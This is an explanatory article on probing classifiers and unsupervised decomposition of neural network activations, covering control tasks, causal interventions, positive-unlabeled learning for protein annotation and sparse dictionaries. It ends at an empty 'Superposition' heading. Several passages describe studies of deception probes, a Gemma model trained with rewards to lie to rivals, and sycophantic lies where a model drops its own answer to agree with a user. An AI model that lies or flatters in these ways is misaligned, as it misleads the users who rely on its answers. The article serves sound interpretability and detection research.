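# Probing classifiers and unsupervised decomposition: finding what a model encodes when labels are missing

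## What a probing classifier measures

Probing classifiers and unsupervised decomposition are two ways to find out what information a neural network holds about its inputs. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the network's internal numbers to predict one property chosen in advance, such as whether a word is plural or whether a protein binds zinc. Training it requires labels, which are recorded judgements that an example has the property or lacks it. Unsupervised decomposition works without labels. It splits the internal numbers into recurring parts, and people work out afterwards what the parts stand for. Both methods belong to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. Researchers apply them to models of text, proteins and DNA, though most of the argument about what a probe measures comes from work on language.

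### Activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. The list a layer produces for one input, or for one position in it (such as a word in a sentence or an amino acid in a protein), is called an activation or a representation. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, the activation for one position has 4,096 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

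Developers don't assign meanings to these numbers. They train a language model to predict the next word, and training adjusts the layers in whatever way lowers the error. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model needs some trace of the fact that "keys" is plural, even though nobody has labeled the word as plural. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers found single units in mid-2010s text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation, although nobody had trained the networks to track these features.

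A property may also turn up in an activation simply because the layer passes along information that was already in the input, as even a network with random weights does.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe for "this word is plural", a researcher collects words in context, each with a label y, which is 1 for plural and 0 otherwise. She runs the text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activation x of each word at one chosen layer. Some of the pairs (x, y) go aside for testing. On the rest she fits a logistic regression:

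p(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation x. The dot product w·x is the sum of each number times its weight. Adding b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid converts the result into a probability. Fitting means searching for the w and b that minimize the average penalty, −ln(probability given to the correct label).

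Suppose activations had only two numbers and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A word with activation (1.5, 0.5) gets 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is 0.82, so the probe answers "plural". A word with activation (0.2, 0.8) gets −1.4, and sigmoid(−1.4) is 0.20, so the probe answers "not plural". The first word adds a penalty of 0.20 if it is plural and 1.70 if it is singular. In the singular case, fitting would shift the weights to lower the word's score. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a straight line (in 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface) that separates the two answers. The vector w, which is the probe's direction, is perpendicular to that line and points towards the "plural" side.

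*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a way to compare layers, and found that probes on deeper layers separated the classes better.

The probe is scored on the examples set aside. If 10 of 100 examples are plural and the probe flags 12 words, 8 of them correctly, it misses 2 plurals and correctly leaves 86 other words unflagged. Its accuracy is 94 per cent, but a probe that always outputs "not plural" would reach 90 per cent. For rare properties, researchers therefore report other measures.

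| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged examples that have the property | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Recall | Share of examples with the property that the probe flags | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between the probe's yes/no answers and the labels; 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance | (8 × 86 − 4 × 2) / √(12 × 10 × 90 × 88) = 0.70 |
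| ROC-AUC (or AUROC) | Chance that a random example with the property scores above a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing | 0.96, if 864 of the 10 × 90 pairs stand in the right order |

ROC-AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. The other four depend on the probability the researcher sets as the cut-off for a "yes", here 0.5.

### Whether the probe did the work

A high score on held-out examples shows that a classifier of this type can predict the property from the activations, which is what researchers mean when they call a property encoded. The probe itself learns from thousands of labelled examples, so the score may not be due to the model alone.

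In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5.

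| Probe and activations | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| Linear, network with untrained context layers | 96.3 | 20.6 |

In the last two rows, the probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than the probe on a network whose context layers are untrained, but its selectivity is higher. This suggests that ELMo has learned something about parts of speech that accuracy alone doesn't show. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe can get most tags right by recognising the word, and the untrained network makes words easy to recognise. Words are harder to recognise from ELMo's second layer, yet the probe there is about as accurate. Hewitt and Liang infer that it must be using information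 the model computed from context.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a survey of criticisms of the method, describes a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. If the aim is to estimate how much information about a property an activation contains, the most powerful probe gives the best estimate. But an activation that preserves the whole input contains everything that could be computed from the input, so a powerful enough probe with enough data will succeed at any task. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which a language model is trained to write captions from the activations of a frozen image network. The language model is formally a very large probe, but its success doesn't show that the image network can write captions. Most researchers who want to learn about the model they are probing therefore use a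 linear probe, and accept that they will miss properties encoded nonlinearly.

Control tasks can give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a random task measures only the probe. That explanation seems right, because how easily a probe memorises random tags also depends on how clearly the activation identifies the word. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that how to extend them to whole sentences is less obvious.

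Recent work still uses controls, but designs them around the specific shortcut a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in ROC-AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. Controls can also undermine a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), six probes for the colour of objects placed the right answer among their top ten predictions at least 82 per cent of the time, but the control probe did as well or better in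 every case. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, and that a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent, since the property may be in a form or layer that the probe did not reach.

### Encoded and used

Even if controls show that the activation carries the property and that the probe didn't learn it on its own, the model may not use it. A probe is trained after the model and plays no part in the model's computation, so its score measures only a correlation between activations and labels. Testing whether later layers use the property requires an intervention.

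One type of intervention deletes the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what remained until linear probes failed. They then measured how much worse the model predicted words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably predict how much deleting that property would hurt the model. However, the deletion was rather imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing random directions did more damage than this procedure in two cases out of three, and that two newer removal methods avoided the problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) says in its subtitle that single-direction ablation is not a necessity test. Deleting only one direction is an even weaker test than the repeated procedure, because a model can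 hold the same information in several places.

Another type changes the property and observes the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They recorded activations for 8,000 names and fitted probes that predict the year rather than a yes or no. Then they replaced the part of one person's activation that lies along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's guess at the decade changed to match. It did not with a plain least-squares probe. That probe predicted the year with a mean squared error of 0.067 (with years scaled to variance 1), but after the swap the error of the model's guess against the new decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights predicted the year less accurately, with an error of 0.25, but swapping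 along its direction reduced the 13.7 to 7.1. A direction optimised for the effect of the swap itself reduced it to 6.4.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Along each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated axes along which they vary), the fitted weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where λ is the size of the penalty and n the number of examples. Take a direction that matters, with covariance 0.5 and variance 1, and a nearly silent one with variance 0.0001 and a stray covariance of 0.0001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.5 and 1, so the silent direction gets twice the weight of the real one. With the penalty that worked best on Llama, λ/n is 10,000/8,000 = 1.25, and the weights become 0.22 and 0.00008.

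The 0.067 is probably due in part to overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored their probes on the same names, with 4,096 weights for 8,000 examples. But they saw the same split in a toy model for which they had enumerated every possible sequence up to the maximum length, so there was no sampling noise to overfit.

A probe can score significantly above chance even when removing its direction has no effect on the model's answers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies language models that give up an answer, and compares three probe directions, each from a different model. The direction that scored 0.632 was clearly better than chance, but removing it changed nothing. Removing the one that scored 0.710 also changed nothing, while removing the one that scored 0.778 lowered the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points.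 Because each direction came from a different model, 0.778 can't be used as a threshold for other models. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that changing the direction will affect the answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a truth probe that scored 1.000, but adding its direction to the activations in increasing amounts, up to 8.6 per cent of their typical length, produced no orderly change in the answers.

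Adding a direction in this way is called steering, and Barez and colleagues treat it as the standard causal test for a probe. They also warn against reading too much into a success, because adding one direction can disturb several things at once, and a direction that works on one set of inputs may fail on another. Steering can show that a direction influences behaviour without showing how the model normally produces that behaviour.

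A model can use only part of the direction a probe finds. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They broke the model's activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned list. Removing parts that weighed heavily in both the probe and the model's own answer flipped up to 27 per cent of its true/false answers. Removing parts that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random parts flipped 1 per cent. When they chose the parts on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The order stayed the same in every run, but this is one small study of one model under instructions to deceive.

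### Splitting first and naming later

Every method so far starts from a property that somebody has named and labelled. Davies and Khakzar describe the alternative as probing in reverse. A researcher trains a network such as a sparse autoencoder, without labels, to rebuild the activations from a limited set of parts, and then checks what the inputs that most strongly activate each part have in common. If they all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher names the part after it. Annotation therefore comes after training instead of before it. A set of labelled sentences can be reused for any number of models, but the parts have to be named again for every new model, layer and decomposition.

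## Why a probe fails where labels are missing

Training a probe requires labels, which can be missing in three different ways. A biologist with a probe for zinc binding may want to run it on a family of proteins that nobody has tested, which is an unlabelled region. She may have to train the probe on a database in which many zinc-binding proteins have no entry for zinc. These proteins are missed positives, and researchers usually count them as negatives. Or the proteins may do something that no biologist has described, and she can't train a probe for such an unnamed property.

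The probe may work well in the unlabelled region, but the biologist can't check whether it does, so "fails" is too strong a word for this case. Missed positives do more damage because they distort both training and scoring, though statistical methods can correct some of the distortion. Probing is impossible only when no one has named the property.

### A known property in an unlabelled region

Laboratories can read DNA much faster than they can work out what it does. *BEND* (Marin, Teufel and colleagues, 2023) tests DNA language models on seven tasks, all using the human genome, partly because it has ample experimental data. Even so, *BEND* has about two million sequences labelled for whether the DNA is open or tightly packed, but only 285 labelled for enhancers, the short segments that regulate a gene from a distance.

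A probe trained on labels from the human genome will return a score for any stretch of a lungfish genome. Its accuracy on held-out human examples doesn't estimate its error on the lungfish, because those examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Under distribution shift, either the activations are spread differently in the new region, or a given activation no longer goes with the property as often as it did. The same problem can occur within one species. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* reports that almost no gene in the curated disease-gene lists used as benchmarks had fewer than 15 publications, so a good score on such a list measures performance on well-studied genes.

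A probe's confidence cannot replace missing labels. A logistic probe computes its probability from w·x + b, whose magnitude grows with distance from the boundary whether or not any training example lay nearby. The toy probe from the previous section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, gives an activation of (6, 1) a score of 10 and therefore a probability of 0.99995. If every training word had activations between 0 and 2, that probability is an extrapolation beyond the training data.

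The labelled data can also fail to determine the probe's direction. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, A and B, each either 1 or −1, and they are equal in every labelled example. Three probes with different weights then give identical results on the labelled data but different results when A and B differ.

| Weights on A and B | Probability in the labelled region (A = 1, B = 1) | Probability in the new region (A = 1, B = −1) |
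|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Adding more examples from the labelled region would never distinguish between these probes. A penalty on large weights would select the middle one, but that choice would have nothing to do with the new region.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* produces this problem in real models with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards to lie to rivals, a truth probe fitted on ally trials scored a ROC-AUC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, meaning it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe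 fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. The second probe had labelled rival examples and about twice as much data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the true bit from the prescribed answer.

A second experiment in the same work gives a stronger reason not to rely on validation scores. It compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted on the prompt under test and one carried over from a reference prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Reversing the worse probe would raise its score to 0.920, but only someone with rival labels would know to reverse it.

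Some shifts in the data harm a probe much more than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. On sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, the probes fell to about 0.55, close to guessing. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction.

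Ying and colleagues also found a quantity that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer (R² = 0.98). It is the cosine of the angle between two probe directions, computed after weighting each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

similarity = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / (√(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) × √(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

Here w₁ is the direction of the existing probe, w₂ is the direction of a probe fitted in the new domain, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Computing Σ takes no labels, but fitting w₂ requires labels from the new domain. So the formula explains why transfer succeeded or failed, but the biologist can't use it to predict whether her probe will work on untested proteins.

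### Missing labels counted as negatives

Protein function databases record what proteins do, but seldom what they don't do. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) remark that a biologist asked which proteins fall outside a specialised database's subject could only answer "all other proteins". Some of those proteins do belong in the database, but nobody has added them yet.

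Suppose a genome has 100 true sites of some kind, and annotators have recorded 60 of them. A perfect detector flags all 100 and nothing else. Against the annotation, 60 of its flags count as correct and 40 as false positives:

- precision = 60/100 = 0.60
- recall = 60/60 = 1.0
- F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 1.0 / (0.60 + 1.0) = 0.75

A detector that flagged only the 60 recorded sites, and so discovered nothing, would have an F1 of 1.0.

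In *Evaluating a variety of text-mined features for automatic protein function prediction*, a manual check of predictions counted as false positives found some that were probably right. For example, the system had linked the protein CERS2 to the making of ceramides, a role described in a published paper but not yet recorded in the database. *Phylogenetic Profiling* explains that a missing annotation is not evidence that the function is missing (the open world assumption), and that scoring as if it were gives biased results.

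If annotators had drawn their 60 sites at random from the 100, measured recall would be right on average. Measured precision would be 0.6 times the true precision, so dividing by 0.6 would correct it.

Elkan and Noto's contribution was to show that a similar correction works for the classifier itself. Let y = 1 if an example has the property and s = 1 if it has a label. Only positives ever receive labels, so

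p(s = 1 | x) = p(s = 1 | x, y = 1) × p(y = 1 | x)

Now assume that every positive has the same chance c of receiving a label, whatever its x. The first factor becomes the constant c, and

p(s = 1 | x) = c × p(y = 1 | x)

The left side is what an ordinary classifier learns when it treats every unlabelled example as negative. Dividing its output by c gives the true probability. With c = 0.6, a site whose true probability is 0.7 receives an output of 0.42, so a cut-off of 0.5 would wrongly reject it. The right cut-off is 0.3. A researcher who only needs a ranking doesn't have to know c, because multiplying every probability by the same constant leaves the order unchanged.

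To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over held-out labelled examples. On synthetic data with a true c of 0.2, they got 0.1928 from 20 such examples. They also tried the method on text records from protein databases, using 2,453 known members of a specialised collection and 4,906 unlabelled records. Earlier manual work had identified 348 of the unlabelled records as members. A classifier trained with all the true labels reached an F1 of 0.947. Without those labels, dividing the classifier's output by c gave 0.931, and counting each unlabelled record as partly positive and partly negative gave 0.942.

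That is a very good result, but about 88 per cent of the positives in the test had labels, far more than one can expect for poorly studied proteins. The estimate of c also depends on the assumption that the activation of every labelled example leaves no doubt that the example is positive. If the average labelled example has only a 0.8 probability of being positive given its activation, the average output is 0.8c, and a true c of 0.6 is estimated as 0.48. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, explain why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Labels can be scarce because the property is rare or because annotators have missed most cases of it, and one can't tell which from the labels alone.

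### When annotators favour well-studied cases

The correction breaks if the chance of a label depends on the example. Bekker and colleagues write that chance as e(x), the propensity score, and the equation becomes

p(s = 1 | x) = e(x) × p(y = 1 | x)

Suppose a protein from a well-known family has a 0.5 probability of binding zinc, and annotators label 90 per cent of the zinc binders in that family. A classifier trained on the labels gives it 0.45. An obscure protein has a 0.9 probability of binding zinc, but annotators label only 10 per cent of the binders among its relatives, so the classifier gives it 0.09. Dividing both scores by an average labelling rate c of 0.6 yields 0.75 and 0.15. Both probabilities are wrong, and so is their order, so a laboratory working down the list would test the well-known protein first.

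Missing labels distort scores in the same way. For example, 50 of the 100 sites might lie in well-studied genes, where annotators recorded all of them, and the other 50 in obscure genes, where they recorded 10.

| Sites the detector flags | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Only the 50 in well-studied genes | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

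The detector that ignores obscure genes now scores clearly higher. Dividing its precision by 0.6 would give 1.67. Precision cannot exceed 1, so this result at least shows that the labels are not a random sample.

The distribution of labels in biology looks much more like this table than like a random draw. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* reports a survey of the Gene Ontology, the standard vocabulary for gene function, that found one gene with over 1,000 annotations, another with 2, and 611 protein-coding genes with none. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all proteins are equally annotated) to 1 (one protein has all the annotations). For experimental annotations of human proteins, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65 from 2013 to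 2022, depending on the measure. The more had been published about a protein by 2013, the more tended to be added over the following years, with a correlation of 0.94.

Part of the bias arises after the experiment. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that large-scale assays detect little-known genes, but that researchers drop them in favour of familiar ones when they report their results.

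Neglected genes differ biologically from popular ones, which could distort a probe's results. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-published human genes with a random sample from the less-published half. The typical neglected gene was about a quarter as active across tissues (a median of 5.5 against 21.1 units), and its protein sequence showed signs of weaker evolutionary constraint. A protein model's activations may well reflect these differences. If they do, a linear probe trained on database labels can improve its score by learning to recognize proteins that resemble well-studied ones, and its score will also improve on a held-out test with the same bias.

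A biased sample of labelled positives can still give a correct ranking. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a case in which annotators mostly miss positives that resemble negatives, as doctors miss diseases with few symptoms. Then e(x), the probability that a positive is labelled, rises with p(y = 1 | x), and the ranking is still correct even though the estimated probabilities are wrong. Favouring famous protein families may make the ranking wrong too, because a family's fame needn't be related to its chance of binding zinc.

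When the propensity e(x) is known, Bekker and colleagues can correct for it. A labelled example with a propensity of 0.1 stands for ten positives, nine of them unlabelled, so the method counts it as ten positives and subtracts nine from the negatives. When e(x) is unknown and can be anything, the problem has no solution, because a scarcity of labels could reflect either a low propensity or a low probability of the property. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on only a few attributes. For instance, one could group proteins by number of publications and assume that labelling is random within each group. Publication count would be a rough guide, though, because Phan and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often papers mention a protein and how much the Gene Ontology records about it. Newer methods still need assumptions. *Learning from biased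 positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) makes a new one about how labelling works instead of estimating propensities.

All of these corrections also need some labels in every region. As e(x) falls towards zero, each labelled example has to represent hundreds of unlabelled positives. At zero, the missed positives form an unlabelled region, with no labelled examples to reweight.

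### Properties nobody has named

Fifty probes give a researcher scores for 50 properties but no information about a 51st, however high those scores are. If a protein model encodes a structural motif that biochemists have never described, no probe trained on existing annotations can identify it as a distinct motif. At best, a probe for a known property scores suspiciously well because the motif and that property tend to occur together.

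Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a concept unknown if the researcher can't specify in advance that it is the one that answers her question. Even a familiar concept can be unknown in this sense. For example, she may know what surprise is but not suspect that surprising headlines attract more clicks. *Position* also distinguishes tasks that take the concept as an input from tasks that produce it as an output. Probing always takes the concept as an input.

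Trying every possible set of labels, without naming them, wouldn't show which ones reflect something the model encodes, because a probe can fit too many of them. Twenty proteins can be split into "yes" and "no" in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 numbers can normally fit every one of those splits perfectly, just as Hewitt and Liang's larger probes memorised random tags.

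Negative results are also hard to interpret, because a probe can fail even when the model encodes the relevant information. Suppose a model encodes two yes/no facts, A and B, each as a separate number in the activation, and a researcher labels examples by whether A and B match. No straight line can separate the matching examples from the rest, and if all four combinations are equally common, the best logistic probe has weights of zero and gives every example a probability of 0.5. The researcher might conclude that the model lacks the information, even though it encodes both facts perfectly. The same thing can happen on a larger scale if researchers label a board-game model's positions by a scheme that doesn't match the model's own variables.

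The choice of layer matters too. In one version of the game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the model had to infer the secret bit instead of reading it in the prompt. A probe trained with labels from both ally and rival trials stayed at chance through layer 16, but reached 0.87 and 0.96 at later layers in two evaluations on Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who had probed only the early layers would have wrongly reported that the bit was absent. Training data can also make a probe miss what a model encodes. Ying and colleagues' probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, but a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, including the lies. The low score therefore did not show that the model lacked a general representation of truth.

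So a null result could mean that the model doesn't encode the concept, that it encodes the concept in another layer or form, that the training examples pointed the probe in the wrong direction, or that the model encodes something similar but divides it up differently. Further probes can rule out some of these explanations, but each new probe needs its own labels, and testing the last explanation requires a label scheme that people may not have thought of.

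### Cheaper labels

Some methods produce labels with little effort, so one could object that labels are no longer so scarce. Five of these methods are worth considering, and they help with unlabelled regions and missed positives.

The oldest method is to copy labels from similar cases. If a new protein resembles one that a laboratory has tested, annotators give it the same function. Biology relies heavily on this sort of inference. *Objective* (2014) reports that of 3.3 million genes from over 1,000 microbes, 0.4 per cent had experimentally documented functions and 76 per cent had annotations from computational methods. Each newly annotated gene then becomes a source for later annotations, so errors spread. If each copy were right 90 per cent of the time and errors never cancelled out, 59 per cent of annotations would be correct after five steps.

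Borrowing labels from neighbouring regions works better when those regions are varied. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes for deceptive text in Google's Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but became fragile when the text changed. After training on a range of writing styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. Kumar could measure this improvement only because labels were available for the new styles. Without such labels, a probe can be applied to a new region, but its error there remains unmeasured. Borrowing can also fill in some missed positives, but mostly near proteins that are already well annotated, so it may deepen the existing bias.

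Weak supervision replaces expert judgements with rough rules or noisy sources, such as "call it a zinc binder if it contains this known sequence pattern". Whether this works depends on where the mistakes fall. If a rule is wrong at random in a fraction r of cases, then

p(rule gives "yes" | x) = r + (1 − 2r) × p(y = 1 | x)

and the ranking survives as long as r is below one half. With r = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.26. But the rule about the sequence pattern is wrong in a systematic way, because it misses every protein that binds zinc by some other means. A probe trained on its output may learn to detect the pattern. Weak supervision is therefore a reasonable repair for missed positives if several rules make different mistakes, and a poor one for a region in which nobody has checked any of the rules.

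In active learning, experts label a small number of examples that seem most useful, typically those about which the probe is least certain. This can correct the probe in an unlabelled region because it adds real labels there, but it tends to miss examples that the probe gets wrong with high confidence. In the example with A and B, the probe with weights 0 and 2 gives a probability of 0.12 where the right answer is "yes", so a search for uncertain cases would miss this error.

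Part of the budget should therefore go to examples drawn at random. If experts test 100 random proteins from the new family and the probe is right about 90, its accuracy there is probably between 84 and 96 per cent. A sample of this size gives a useful estimate unless the property is rare. If only one protein in 1,000 binds zinc, a random 100 will usually contain no binders. Testing the proteins that the probe flags would still measure its precision, but not how many binders it had missed.

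Labels can also become available after a prediction is made. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* describes the CAFA2 contest, in which entrants submitted predictions for proteins and the organisers scored the predictions for proteins that gained experimental annotations after the deadline. This measures error on proteins that had no labels at the time of prediction, but only on those that somebody chose to study in the meantime.

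The strongest reply to the claim that probes fail where labels are missing is probably that language models can write the labels, at least for text. Ying and colleagues studied five kinds of truth. For four of them, they had Gemini 3 Pro write pairs of true and false statements, about 1,200 statements for each kind, and removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. For sycophantic lies, they took the labels from the model's own behaviour. They asked it a question with no context, asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer, and recorded whether it switched to that answer. With methods like these, researchers can usually label a known property of text fairly quickly.

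Proteins are harder to label than triangles, because a person can check whether a shape has three sides but not whether an untested protein binds zinc. A language model trained on the literature could recover missed positives like CERS2, where a paper reports a function that the database lacks. For functions that no experiment has examined, the model has no better evidence than biologists do, and it may be biased, as they are, toward well-known protein families.

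A language model can propose new concepts as well as label old ones, and this comes closest to helping with unnamed properties. Peng and colleagues discuss it in connection with concept bottleneck models, networks that must make their predictions through a fixed list of human concepts. Domain experts wrote the list in the original version, and language models write it in some recent ones. A longer list is more likely to include the right concept, but a person or a language model still has to propose that concept before training starts, and the activations play no part in choosing it.

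## How decomposition works without labels

Unsupervised decomposition needs no list of concepts, because it takes its parts from the activations themselves. It writes each activation x as a sum:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + error

The offset b is the same for every input and usually lies near the average activation. Each d is a direction in activation space, also the same for every input, and its z is the strength of that direction on a given input. The error is the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. The directions d₁ to dₙ form the dictionary, and a feature is one of these directions together with its strengths.

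The sum alone doesn't determine the parts. The activation (3, 1) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it also equals 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), and any two directions that don't lie on one line would also work. A method therefore has to add a constraint. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) express clustering, non-negative factorisation and sparse autoencoders as versions of this sum that "only differ in their constraints".

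| Method | Constraint on the strengths | Constraint on the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | None | At right angles to one another, each capturing as much of the remaining variance as possible |
| Clustering | One strength is 1 and the rest are 0 | None; each direction is the centre of a cluster |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Never negative | No negative entries |
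| Independent component analysis | Statistically independent of one another | Usually no more directions than dimensions |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Only a few differ from 0 on any input | May outnumber the dimensions |

Each constraint amounts to an assumption about how the activations arise. Clustering assumes that every input belongs to one type. If inputs combine 20 yes/no properties freely, clustering needs a separate cluster for each of about a million combinations. Non-negative factorisation suits layers whose outputs are never negative, such as those that end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) restates the classical result that, in independent component analysis, the directions are unique apart from their order and scale if the strengths are independent and at most one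 of them has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Two Gaussian strengths with the same spread would produce a round cloud of activations, which looks the same after any rotation.

### Three directions in a plane

Suppose a model stores three properties in activations that have only two numbers. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Every input has exactly one of the properties, always at strength 2, and all three are equally common. The only possible activations are (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73).

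Principal component analysis ranks axes by variance. The horizontal values are 2, −1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a variance of (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. The vertical values are 0, 1.73 and −1.73, with a variance of (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2. The covariance between them is 0, so every other axis in the plane also has a variance of 2, and the method cannot rank one above another. On a finite sample, the axes it returned would depend on sampling noise. If they were the horizontal and vertical axes, the input (−1, 1.73) would get strengths of −1 and 1.73, so two parts would be active on an input with a single property.

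A sparse code for the same activation has strengths of 0, 2 and 0. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the resulting activation unchanged. Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 therefore give (−1, 1.73) just as exactly, as do strengths of −2, 0 and −2. Only the requirement to use as few directions as possible selects the code that matches how the activation arose.

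The remaining methods do less well. Clustering would find the three points, but only because the strength never varies. If it ranged from 0 to 10, the points for each property would spread along a line, and clustering would split them into several clusters. Standard independent component analysis can't return three directions in two dimensions, and the strengths here aren't independent, since each property rules out the others. Non-negative factorisation can't reproduce negative numbers.

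The example deliberately disadvantages principal components. In real activations, the variance differs from axis to axis, so the leading components are well defined. They must still be at right angles to each other, can't outnumber the dimensions, and depend heavily on the data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, fitted dictionaries to the same models' activations on different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the sparse directions had a close match in the dictionary from another collection. For principal components, the figure was typically about 1 per cent and never exceeded 15 per cent.

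### Superposition

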